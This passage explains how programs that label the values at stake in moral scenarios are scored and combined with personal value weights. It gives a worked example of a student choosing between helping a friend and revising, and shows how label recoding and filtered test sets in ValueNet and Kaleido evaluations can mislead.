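On everyday actions from Social Chemistry, the program's verdicts were right 48.2% of the time, barely more than the 46.7% from always giving the most common answer. Adjusting its outputs to fit the dataset raised accuracy to 63.0%. Delphi, which learned directly from moral judgments, reached 78.0%. The program did much better on another set of short moral stories, where it was right 75.4% of the time against a baseline of 50.0%.

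Adding up entries can count the same concern several times, as with GPT-4's list for the speeding husband. Kaleido's filter removes similar entries but can miss duplicates that are worded differently.

The rule also doesn't account for how much a particular person cares about each value. Relevance measures whether a value applies to a situation, and it is the same for every user. Users can remove a value by setting its weight to zero, but the program has no measure of how much they care about the others.

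To choose for a particular person, a program needs that person's value priorities as well as the labels. The simplest rule multiplies each label by the priority of its value and adds up the products:

score of an action = sum over values of (priority × label)

Suppose a student must choose between helping a friend move house the day before an exam (action A) and staying in to revise (action B). Helping promotes benevolence and harms achievement. Revising promotes achievement and is labelled 0 for benevolence because the friend has other helpers.

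| Action | Benevolence | Achievement | Score with priorities 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with priorities 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, help the friend | +1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B, revise | 0 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A, if the −1 becomes 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A student who gives benevolence a weight of 0.6 and achievement a weight of 0.4 should revise, because revising scores 0.4 and helping the friend scores 0.2. Now suppose workers disagreed about whether a lost evening harms achievement, and the dataset recodes that −1 label as 0, as ValueNet's augmented version does with some disputed scenarios. Helping the friend then scores 0.6, and the choice is reversed. A model can also reverse the choice by predicting a value closer to 0 for that label. With these weights, any prediction above −0.5 is enough.

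The choice can also change without any labelling error. For a student with a weight of 0.7 on benevolence and 0.3 on the other value, helping the friend scores 0.4 under the original labels and the alternative scores 0.3. Under these labels, helping scores higher whenever the weight on benevolence is above two thirds. After the recoding, it scores higher whenever that weight is above one half, so the decision changes for everyone whose weight is between one half and two thirds.

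Improving the detector can't supply those weights, because the labels don't contain them. The labels also don't record the size of an effect, so missing one evening of revision can count as much against an action as missing the exam.

### Test sets without contested cases

At least three of four workers agreed on the label for every scenario in ValueNet's test set, but the text users type into a detector can include contested cases.

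A detector can be considerably less accurate across all scenarios than on those that pass the filter. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of the scenarios that pass. On a scenario that fails, at most two of the four workers gave the same answer, so any prediction disagrees with at least half of them. If 83% of scenarios pass, which is one possibility consistent with ValueNet's published agreement, the detector's answer would be acceptable at most 0.83 × 90% + 0.17 × 50% = 83% of the time. If only 65% pass, the maximum is 76%. Both figures are overestimates because they ignore the workers who were outvoted on the scenarios that passed.

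Contested cases may also be more common in actual use than they were in the data before filtering. People are more likely to ask for advice when their values conflict, as with a lie that would spare a friend's feelings, than to ask whether it is unkind to abandon a friend in hospital.

A filtered test set also can't show whether a detector becomes less confident when people disagree. A program would need that drop in confidence to ask the user instead of guessing. Sorensen and colleagues tested something close to this with Kaleido, using 687 moral scenarios with a fairly clear answer and 680 ambiguous ones. They measured how evenly Kaleido's verdict was spread between supporting and opposing the action. The spread helped distinguish ambiguous scenarios from clear ones, although nobody had trained Kaleido to do so.

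They found the same with Social Chemistry's judgments, but that test was easier than real use would be. It compared judgments that workers thought at least 99% of people would share with those that workers thought fewer than half would share, and left out everything in between.
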